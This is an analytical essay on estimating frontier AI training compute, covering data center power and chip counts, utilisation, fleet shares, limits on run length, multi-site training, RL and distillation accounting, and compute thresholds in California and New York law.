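According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, most of the missing capacity was never going to open in 2026. Energy Abundance, for example, had announced a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site. The Texas grid operator had received requests to connect more than 410 GW of large loads, although the state's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as likely to go ahead once its developer has at least two of three things: land, a source of power, and permits. SemiAnalysis sells the forecasts it was defending, but separating likely projects from unlikely ones is useful, because adding up press releases will overestimate the power available and relying on news of cancellations may underestimate it.

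Well-funded projects also get delayed. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that in the first half of 2027 it would begin delivering a New Mexico campus intended for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for the campus's first power to 2029, because the gas pipeline that the campus needs had no approved route. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated that November, still listed the campus for completion in 2028, with 1,750 MW for computing. The two trackers disagree by at least a year about the schedule of one of the five largest sites planned in the United States.

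### From the power supply to the chips

Even for an existing site, a gigawatt can refer to facility power, which covers everything on the site, or IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI ranks data centers by IT power, but announced figures often aren't labeled as either. If the gigawatt in the example were IT power, the site would hold about 496,000 GPUs instead of 367,000, and the run would reach 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

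Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. These are peak values for the hottest days, when cooling uses the most electricity. Annual averages can be much lower, and Google reported 1.09 for 2025. Using an annual average to calculate peak capacity overestimates the number of chips. In late November 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch's database had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

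Much of the IT power goes to equipment other than AI chips. A Blackwell GPU in this rack draws at most 1,200 W by itself. Epoch multiplies this by 1.74 to include processors, memory, networking and other equipment, giving 2.1 kW of IT power per GPU. In the 1 GW example, only about 440 MW goes to the GPUs. SemiAnalysis gives an "all-in" figure of 1.87 kW per GPU, which can hardly include cooling, because the rack alone draws 1.83 kW per GPU. Dividing a full gigawatt of facility power by 1.87 kW would give 535,000 GPUs, nearly 50% more than in Epoch's calculation.

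The type of chip matters as much as the number of watts. In Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026, the Abilene campus had 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips. Assuming Blackwell GPUs for every gigawatt would overestimate New Carlisle's computing power by about half.

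Even a published chip count can be misleading. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" containing two GPUs, so an NVL72 rack has 36 GB200s and 72 GPUs. Epoch has found that when people in the industry mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Someone who took them to mean superchips would estimate twice the site's actual computing power.

### Utilisation and time

Utilisation is harder to check from outside than any earlier quantity in the calculation. Epoch assumed 30% for its 10 GW study, while the estimates in its model database range from 17% to 55%, with GPT-4 at about 34%. The best recent evidence comes from open technical reports and benchmarks.

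*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports tests on more than 2,000 H100s. Better software on the same chips raised utilisation in 16-bit training of a GPT-3-sized model from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December. In 8-bit training, utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. Switching to 8-bit doubles the peak speed, but at the December utilisation rates it made training only about 1.5 times as fast. A projection that combines the 8-bit peak with a utilisation measured in 16-bit would therefore be more than a third too high.

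GPT-3 is an easy case because it is not a mixture-of-experts model. Mixture-of-experts models require chips to pass tokens to one another, and their published utilisation is lower. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, reports 368 × 10^12 FLOP/s per H100 in an 8-bit test with DeepSeek-V3. That is 19% of the chip's 8-bit peak, and the test spread tokens evenly across the expert subnetworks, which real training does only roughly. GPUs in Blackwell racks each processed about three times as many tokens as an H100. Their peak is about 2.5 times as high, so their utilisation was probably around 22%.

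The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an actual pretraining run on B300s, a later Blackwell chip. Utilisation was 21% of the 16-bit peak during steady training and 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. At 18% of the 16-bit peak, the 1 GW example would give 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, less than a third of Epoch's figure. OpenAI and Google can probably achieve higher utilisation, since they have large teams dedicated to it, but 30% of an 8-bit peak looks fairly optimistic for a mixture-of-experts model.

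Beam's 18% is an average over completed training steps, so it excludes time when the cluster wasn't training. A projection should subtract that downtime from the length of the run. Epoch AI reports that data centers typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Multiplying the example by another 60–80% would be wrong, because some of that loss is already in the utilisation figure and some belongs in the number of days. Run lengths vary by more than any of these corrections, but 100 days is close to what Epoch has found for Grok 3 and Llama 3.

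### How outsiders estimate a site's capacity

Companies rarely publish the IT power of a site, but they can't easily hide the equipment that cools it. AI servers run so hot that the cooling units stand outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI buys satellite images sharp enough to count the units and the fans on each one. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it worked out how the heat that a unit can remove depends on its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. The estimate is then

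IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying by the peak PUE gives facility power.

Epoch counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the usual conversion. In other checks, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But the method can fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no visible fans outside.

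Air quality permits provide another estimate of a data center's power. Most data centers have diesel generators for emergencies and need a permit to run them, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. Companies often install enough to supply the whole site, but increasingly they install much less at the largest sites. When Epoch finds several kinds of evidence, it compares them before choosing a figure. For one type of building at Abilene, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

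Epoch still has to work out which chips are inside. If the owner hasn't disclosed them, Epoch assumes the company installed the chips it had bought up to three months before the site opened. For the record-holding sites, Epoch expects its estimate of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 and its estimated opening date to be within three months, again 80% of the time. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

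SemiAnalysis uses much of the same evidence for more sites. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks over 6,000 facilities through property records, permits, satellite images and utility filings, and compares the power available with shipments of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells the model to companies, whereas Epoch publishes its methods. This difference makes disagreements between the two hard to settle. For example, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch ranked New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

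SemiAnalysis divides the life of a site into five stages: land and permits, groundbreaking, the building and its equipment, connection to power, and working computers. A site with a finished building has reached only the third stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus in New Jersey whose developer promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025. The walls and roof went up very quickly, but the cooling and electrical equipment took months longer, and by mid-December only about 25 MW of capacity had power. The first 50 MW building took 10 or 11 months instead of the promised four, which was still quick for the industry.

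Once a data center has power, the chips still have to arrive and work reliably. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found that nobody was yet running frontier-scale training on GB200 racks, because of hardware failures and immature software. If a projection uses the day the power comes on as the start date for a training run, that date will therefore be too early, especially for a new type of chip.

These delays can make forecasts too optimistic, including Epoch AI's own. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. By late November 2026, Meta's Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta had 636 MW. Even with a PUE of 1.4, both would be below 1 GW of facility power. The forecast may have been optimistic partly because Epoch AI dates each milestone to the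 earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached that level of power.

### Counting in GPT-4s

In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, published by Epoch, Lee (2025) calculated that the Atlanta site had enough capacity in December 2025 to complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that is 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, about the total used to train Grok 4. A 100-day run on the entire site would use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

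Lee counted 16-bit operations, to match GPT-4. Lee's figure of 23 GPT-4s a month seems too high for the 370,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch's June 2026 list gives the Atlanta site at the end of 2025. At GPT-4's utilisation of 34%, the site would complete about 16 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and it would need 50% utilisation to complete 23. Epoch has probably lowered its estimate of the site since Lee's calculation.

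Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4s a month by the end of 2027. That is 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month, or 1.6 × 10^28 in 100 days, which equals the lowest trend target for December 2027. In late 2025 Epoch expected the site to be complete by September 2027, but it has since moved the date to the second quarter of 2028. In the June list, the largest site at the end of 2027 is a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents. At 34% utilisation, it could complete about 150 GPT-4s a month. A 100-day run on the whole site would reach 1 × 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10^28 in 8-bit, so it would meet the lowest trend target only in 8-bit.

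### Growth of the largest site

The largest data center has grown 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months, which is slower than the 4–5x trend. But Epoch AI fitted this rate to only ten records. When it randomly varied their sizes and dates within the likely errors, most of the fitted rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x, so growth of 4–5x a year remains possible.

More power accounts for most of the increase. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports Campos and Cottier's finding that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3x a year. The remaining factor of 1.4 must come from more computing per watt. This agrees well with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year.

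By late November, xAI's Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100-equivalents, already more than the 1.1 million at which Epoch expected the record to stay until October 2027. That is very close to the 1.4 million that the seven-month trend would give for that date. The pause that Epoch expected now looks shorter, but Cedar Rapids would be 2.4 times as large as Colossus 2 a year later, which is still below the trend's 3.3x a year.

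If the largest site grows by 3.3x a year, training compute needs another factor of 1.2 a year to grow by 4x, or 1.5 to grow by 5x. Until 2025, this extra growth came from longer runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems and reports that the peak speed of the largest company-owned ones had grown by 3.0x a year since 2019, measured in whichever number format was fastest. The speed that the largest training runs needed had grown by 3.4x a year, a difference that could be due to chance. The runs had also become 1.4 times as long each year. Faster systems and longer runs together account for growth of 4–5x a year in training compute.

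Developers could also use more of each site. Pilz and colleagues found that, throughout the period, the largest systems were about ten times as fast as the largest runs needed. That leaves room for runs to grow, but only up to the size of the site. In late 2025, Epoch calculated that a run growing at 5x a year from Grok 4, which had used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, would need 2.5 million two years later. The first site of that size in the June list is Cedar Rapids in November 2027. A run on that trend would take more than two-thirds of the site, then the world's largest data center, as soon as it opened, unless the run lasted longer than Grok 4's.

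Raising utilisation from 30% to 45% would make up the difference for only one year at 5x growth, and few large runs have done much better than 45%. Changing the number format would also help only once. Blackwell chips are twice as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so if developers learned to train large models in 4-bit, they could double their operation counts with no new data centers. It is doubtful whether that doubling should count as a return to the old trend, since each operation would be less precise.

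The remaining possibility is to link several sites, which was the main subject of Epoch's 10 GW study. Epoch considered 23 data centers spread over the eastern United States, each with its own copy of the model. At every training step, each site would process part of the data and calculate how the parameters should change. The sites would then combine their results over a 4,800 km ring of optical fiber. Epoch's example model had 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and each step took about 4.8 seconds. Exchanging the results took about 0.22 seconds, so even if the sites could not compute during the exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and racks.

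Google had already split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia had trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch still expected companies to prefer single campuses wherever they could get the power, because long-distance links add engineering work and more points of failure.

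## How much of a cluster one run gets, and for how long

In the examples of 10 GW and 1 GW clusters, a single run used the whole site for 100 days. Real runs usually get a smaller share of a company's chips, because the company has many other uses for them, but runs can also last longer. A run on a tenth of the chips for nine months performs about as many operations as a run on a third of them for just under three months. Satellite images don't show how a company divides its chips among these uses, so most of the evidence comes from financial documents.

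### What else the chips are for

Much of a developer's compute goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and development (R&D).

R&D includes far more than the final training run that produces a released model. Developers run experiments at several scales to find out which ideas work before they risk hundreds of millions of dollars on them. They use existing models to generate synthetic training data, and they train some models that they never release. RL also needs many chips to generate attempts at tasks. A developer may also train several models in the same period. Between spring 2024 and spring 2025, OpenAI released or announced GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video model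 Sora Turbo and several reasoning models.

A developer can't always move chips from one use to another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models to their own customers, and Anthropic pays for the chips used to do this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and notes that a developer may be unable to reassign such chips to research.

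### Evidence from spending

The most detailed estimate for a leading developer covers OpenAI in 2024. According to documents it showed investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, which brought R&D compute to about $5 billion. It then estimated from model sizes and chip rental prices that the final training runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of this, since the midpoints of Epoch's ranges for its cluster, duration and rental price give a cost of around $400 million.

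Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. They made the same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million in the year studied. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier spend proportionally more on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only guess was between $5 million and $51 million.

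Denain and Wu point out that these are shares of spending, not of operations. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for more than a tenth of the operations.

A final run can get more than a tenth of a company's chips, because it lasts only part of the year. A run that takes a third of the chips for three months uses only a twelfth of the year's compute. Epoch thinks that GPT-4.5 trained from about May to September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's fleet, meaning all the chips it used, grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew steadily, it had around 210,000 in the middle of the run, and GPT-4.5 took between a fifth and a half of them. Epoch's alternative estimate of the fleet, based on spending, would lower that share to between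 a sixth and two-fifths. Nesov's assumption that a company's largest run gets up to a third of its chips is therefore reasonable, at least by the standard of 2024.

There is less evidence for 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. A run costing $500 million, the figure Bengio and colleagues gave for the largest runs in early 2026, would be around 6% of that spending.

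In September 2026 Anthropic also released figures on how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover one week, 13 to 20 July, in which safety work took about 6% of the company's R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is little help in estimating the share used by final runs, which could be almost none of the other 94% or most of it. One week would be a poor guide anyway, since a large run may have finished the week before. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements, which could eventually produce better evidence.

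### What a share of each fleet could train

Epoch AI has estimated how many chips OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) were using at the end of 2025. For OpenAI, it started from the company's own figures for the power of its computing equipment, which were 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It converted these into chip counts using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it uses a figure of 1.4 GW from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI.

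The last two columns of the table show what a tenth or a third of each fleet could train in 100 days, at 30% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | A tenth of the fleet (FLOP) | A third of the fleet (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
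| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

None of the five companies could have reached 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the lowest trend target for December 2026, in a 100-day run on a third of the chips it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have needed a total fleet of about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its fleet grew by 3–4x a year, it passed 2.3 million in the spring of 2026, early enough for a 100-day run to reach the target well before the end of the year. The highest target, 10^28 FLOP, would take a third of about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. At the same growth rates, OpenAI would have that many between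 November 2026 and February 2027, too late to finish a 100-day run in 2026.

Companies may choose to use much less. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. On the same assumptions, Anthropic could have done 10^26 FLOP of training in 100 days with under 2% of its end-2025 fleet.

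### Why runs longer than nine months lose out

A developer can also raise training compute without extra chips by making a run longer. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by about 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts a run commits to the chips and methods available at the time. A rival aiming for the same release date could start later, buy better chips with the same money, use better algorithms and end up with a better model despite training for less time. Epoch estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold each year, with an interval of 2x to 6x, and that chips deliver 1.35x as much computing per dollar each year.

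A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. If a run must end on a fixed date, each extra year of length means starting a year earlier, with resources that are 3 × 1.35 ≈ 4 times less effective. For a run of L years, the useful result is proportional to

L × e^(−gL), where g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

This is largest when L = 1/g, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch's median is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

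The limit on how long a training run can last depends far more on progress in algorithms than in chips. If only chips improved, runs could last more than three years. The limit would be about 12 months if algorithms improved by 2x a year, and less than six months if they improved by 6x. Any estimate of the limit is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure.

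The loss from missing the optimum is small. By the same formula, a 100-day run delivers 71% of the useful result of the optimal 8.6-month run with 38% of the training compute. A run of a full year delivers 94% of that result. A developer with competitors about to release new models might well decide that the extra improvement isn't worth the wait, so nine months is better read as a ceiling than as a prediction.

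Epoch's model leaves out growth in budgets. An earlier version included it, so a company that waited could also afford more chips, and this pushed the limit below six months. Epoch now thinks the effect is weaker, because developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, though this takes engineering work.

### When runs stop getting longer

On current trends, Epoch expects run lengths to reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A rough check gives a similar date. If runs lasted 100 days at the start of 2025 and lengthened by 1.4x a year, they would reach 8.6 months in late 2027. If they lengthened by only 13% a year, the rate in Epoch's projection of model counts, they wouldn't reach that length until late 2032.

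Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of one year instead and arrives at March 2029. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs. That seems too high, since training compute grew by 4.8x a year and runs lengthened by 1.4x a year, which accounts for just over a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

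If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8x a year to about 3.4x. Epoch got a similar figure, 3.2x (interval 2.3x to 4.3x), by calculating how much compute past models' hardware could have delivered in a run of fixed length. Both rates are below the 4–5x trend, so to stay on it developers would have to add chips to each run faster than before, by expanding their fleets or giving one run a larger share.

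Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a training run on a third of its chips would have used only 3–5% of the world total. But OpenAI's chips are spread over many sites.

### Training across several sites

If OpenAI's fleet triples in 2026, a third of it would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. No single site, including Colossus 2, was that large in late November. A projection that starts from the largest site assumes that the whole run has to fit there. If developers can link sites, the run is limited by how much of the fleet they can connect. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the record for a single site, which grew by 3.3x a year.

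Epoch lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as trained across several clusters. Google's clusters were close together, and Nvidia's 1,000 km test used a model far smaller than the one in Epoch's 10 GW study, so neither is good evidence that a frontier model can be trained across a continent.

In that study, the sites exchange their gradients (the calculated changes to the parameters) after every batch of data. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, so the distance between sites matters less. But above a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding more data to a batch brings little benefit. Epoch AI put this size at 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would then need 1.8 million steps in 100 days, which gives the 4.8 seconds per step.

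The 0.22 seconds per exchange in Epoch's estimate is the sum of two delays. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fiber, or 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km ring. Sending the gradients would take another 0.19 seconds, because 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to 1.15 × 10^15 bits and the connection would carry 6 × 10^15 bits a second. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. An ordinary business internet connection would be far too slow, since in a second it could send the gradients of a model with only about 560 million parameters.

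The weakest assumption in this calculation is the batch size, which Epoch extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, Epoch's run would need a step every 0.27 seconds, and gradient exchanges of 0.22 seconds could make the run about 80% longer instead of 5%. The critical batch size rises with the amount of data, so a run this large could probably use bigger batches than DeepSeek did, but how much bigger is uncertain. The runs projected for 2026 and 2027 would be easier to split, because they are several times smaller and their models would have fewer gradients to exchange.

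Epoch chose a run that consisted entirely of pretraining because that is the hardest case. RL and synthetic data generation are easier to divide between sites, so the size of the largest site is less of a limit when they make up more of a model's training.

Linking sites would also make it easier to find power. According to Epoch, US requests to connect loads of more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Several smaller sites could use spare capacity at existing power plants. Epoch placed its 23 sites beside gas plants with 300 to 800 MW to spare, although it doubted that these particular plants would be ready to supply data centers.

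Even so, Epoch expects developers to prefer linked sites mainly above 10 GW. In that case, single sites should be enough for most runs projected for 2026 and 2027. Nesov's 2027 model, for instance, needs 1 GW, which Amazon's New Carlisle site already had by late November 2026. Microsoft may link sites sooner. It plans a network for training across distant regions, even though its Fairwater site in Wisconsin alone is due to reach several gigawatts.

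## What counts as one training run

The calculations so far treat a run as a single job that starts on one day, uses a fixed set of chips and ends with a finished model. But developers now pretrain a base model, put it through RL and release it, then train it further, often on data that a larger model generated, and release it again. "The largest run" could therefore mean pretraining alone, the pretraining and post-training of one released model, all the training for a line of models that share a base, or the training of a released model plus that of the larger model that generated data for it.

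Including post-training in a run's total compute made little difference when post-training used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. It can now make the total several times larger.

### Attempts in reinforcement learning

The formula of six FLOP per parameter and token assumes that the training text already exists. In pretraining it does, so the model needs only a forward pass (two FLOP) and a backward pass (four). In RL the model first has to generate the text, one token at a time, with a forward pass for each token. After the model's attempts are scored, training takes another forward pass and a backward pass over the ones it uses. Even if it uses every attempt, RL takes about eight FLOP per parameter and token instead of six.

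The gap widens when developers discard attempts. Many RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a task that the model always solves, or never solves, provides nothing to learn from. If only a fraction f of the generated tokens goes into updates, then

RL compute ≈ (6 + 2/f) × active parameters × tokens used in updates

The multiplier is 14 if a developer uses a quarter of the tokens, and 26 if it uses a tenth. Scoring the attempts with another model adds more compute. Applying the usual formula only to a developer's published pretraining token count leaves out RL.

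An estimate based on hardware includes the compute used to generate attempts, but it needs a separate utilisation figure for RL. A chip that generates text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. It may also have to wait for the longest attempts to finish or for test programs to run. A chip therefore usually performs fewer FLOP in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining.

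When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. An even split would put its pretraining at 2.5 × 10^26, little more than half of Epoch's 4.6 × 10^26 estimate for Grok 3. If Grok 4 had as much pretraining as Grok 3 and an equal amount of RL, its total would be about 9 × 10^26. So either Grok 4 had much less pretraining than Grok 3, or one of the estimates is wrong, or the chart did not show FLOP.

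The chart may have shown chip time rather than FLOP. Suppose xAI divided Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours equally between pretraining and RL, and achieved 40% utilisation in pretraining and 15% in RL, both at 16-bit precision. Pretraining would then use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and RL 0.7 × 10^26. RL would take half the chip time but only about 27% of the FLOP, and the total would be half of Epoch's estimate. The two utilisation rates are guesses, but they show that an equal split of chip time can be a very unequal split of FLOP. Counting pretraining alone would move Grok 4 from the bottom of the range for the 4–5x trend to well below it.

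### Teachers and synthetic data

In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. The student may train on text the teacher generated, or it may learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Either way, some of the student's ability comes from computation that was not part of its own training run.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the clearest public example. Meta announced it in April 2025, while it was still in training, as the teacher of two smaller models, Scout and Maverick. It released the two students but not Behemoth. Meta gave Behemoth's size as 288 billion active parameters and its training data as more than 30 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

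6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI has the same figure in its list of large models and calls it preliminary. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the teacher's training compute would make Maverick's total 24 times as large.

A compromise would be to count only the compute used to run the teacher for the student. A forward pass by Behemoth over all of Maverick's data would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, still more than five times the compute used to train Maverick itself. Meta avoided most of this computation by training the models together. Behemoth was already processing most of the same data for its own training, so Meta could use those outputs for Maverick too. Because these forward passes served both models, assigning them to either one is arbitrary.

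Adding the teacher's whole training run to each student's total can count the same computation many times, because a teacher can have many students. But leaving the teacher out greatly understates the compute that went into creating the student. Epoch AI raised the question of whether to count the teacher in its essay on GPT-5 but did not answer it. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to produce training data for GPT-5, counting the teacher would give GPT-5 a higher total than GPT-4.5, instead of a lower one.

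Developers occasionally say whether a larger model was involved in training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that no larger or more expensive model was involved. This makes its compute figure unusually easy to interpret. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but the total compute behind them could differ greatly depending on whether they were trained using a teacher model.

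### When a new version is a new run

A developer that starts from random parameter values has clearly begun a new run. Continued pretraining is less clear, because the developer trains an existing model on additional general data, sometimes trillions of tokens. The new version's training compute can then be counted either from the previous version or from the start of the original run.

Where it can, Epoch AI records both a model's training compute, which includes any pretrained base model, and its fine-tuning compute, which covers any distinct phase that clearly starts from a pretrained model. Developers rarely publish enough to determine the fine-tuning figure, so Epoch AI has it for only 260 of 3,731 models. Epoch AI's figure for training time, unlike the one for training compute, leaves out a base model that the developer had already published. Dividing training compute by training time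 would therefore overestimate the speed of the cluster that trained a later version.

When Epoch AI counts models above a compute threshold, it tries to count distinct new training runs. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3, so Epoch counts the two as one model. This avoids counting one base model with a dozen variants as a dozen large runs. It also means that a variant adds nothing to the count, even if its RL alone would have exceeded the threshold.

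The European Commission treats further training by a model's original developer differently from training by other companies. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

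### Models that stay inside the company

Behemoth appears in public datasets only because Meta announced it. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) wrote in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which introduced Epoch's dataset of large models, that some labs may keep large models secret and that nobody outside the labs knows how many. Models also enter datasets after their release, which may come months after training.

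Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the largest models of any period are probably public knowledge, and that its data mostly misses smaller ones. That was reasonable when developers released their largest models as products. The assumption is weaker now because a developer can recoup the cost of a large model without releasing it, by using it to train smaller models that are cheaper to run for customers.

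Training compute can be hard to estimate even after a model is released. Eight of the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP had no compute estimate, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch's benchmark method doesn't cover reasoning models, so the models with the most reinforcement learning often have the least data on training compute.

### Counting rules in law

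Regulators use training compute to decide which developers must follow rules for the most advanced models, so they have had to define what counts toward it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), that total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications". The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

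New York's legislature began with a broader definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also included any model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's own final run cost more than $5 million. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so it covered synthetic data too. This clause would not have covered Behemoth's students, because Behemoth was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

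Because of the $100 million condition, the number format used in training could have determined whether a model met the definition. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At about $2 an hour, the rate suggested by Epoch's figures for Grok 4 (roughly $500 million for 246 million hours), the run would cost about $140 million. In 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, the same number of operations would cost about $93 million, so the definition would not have covered the model.

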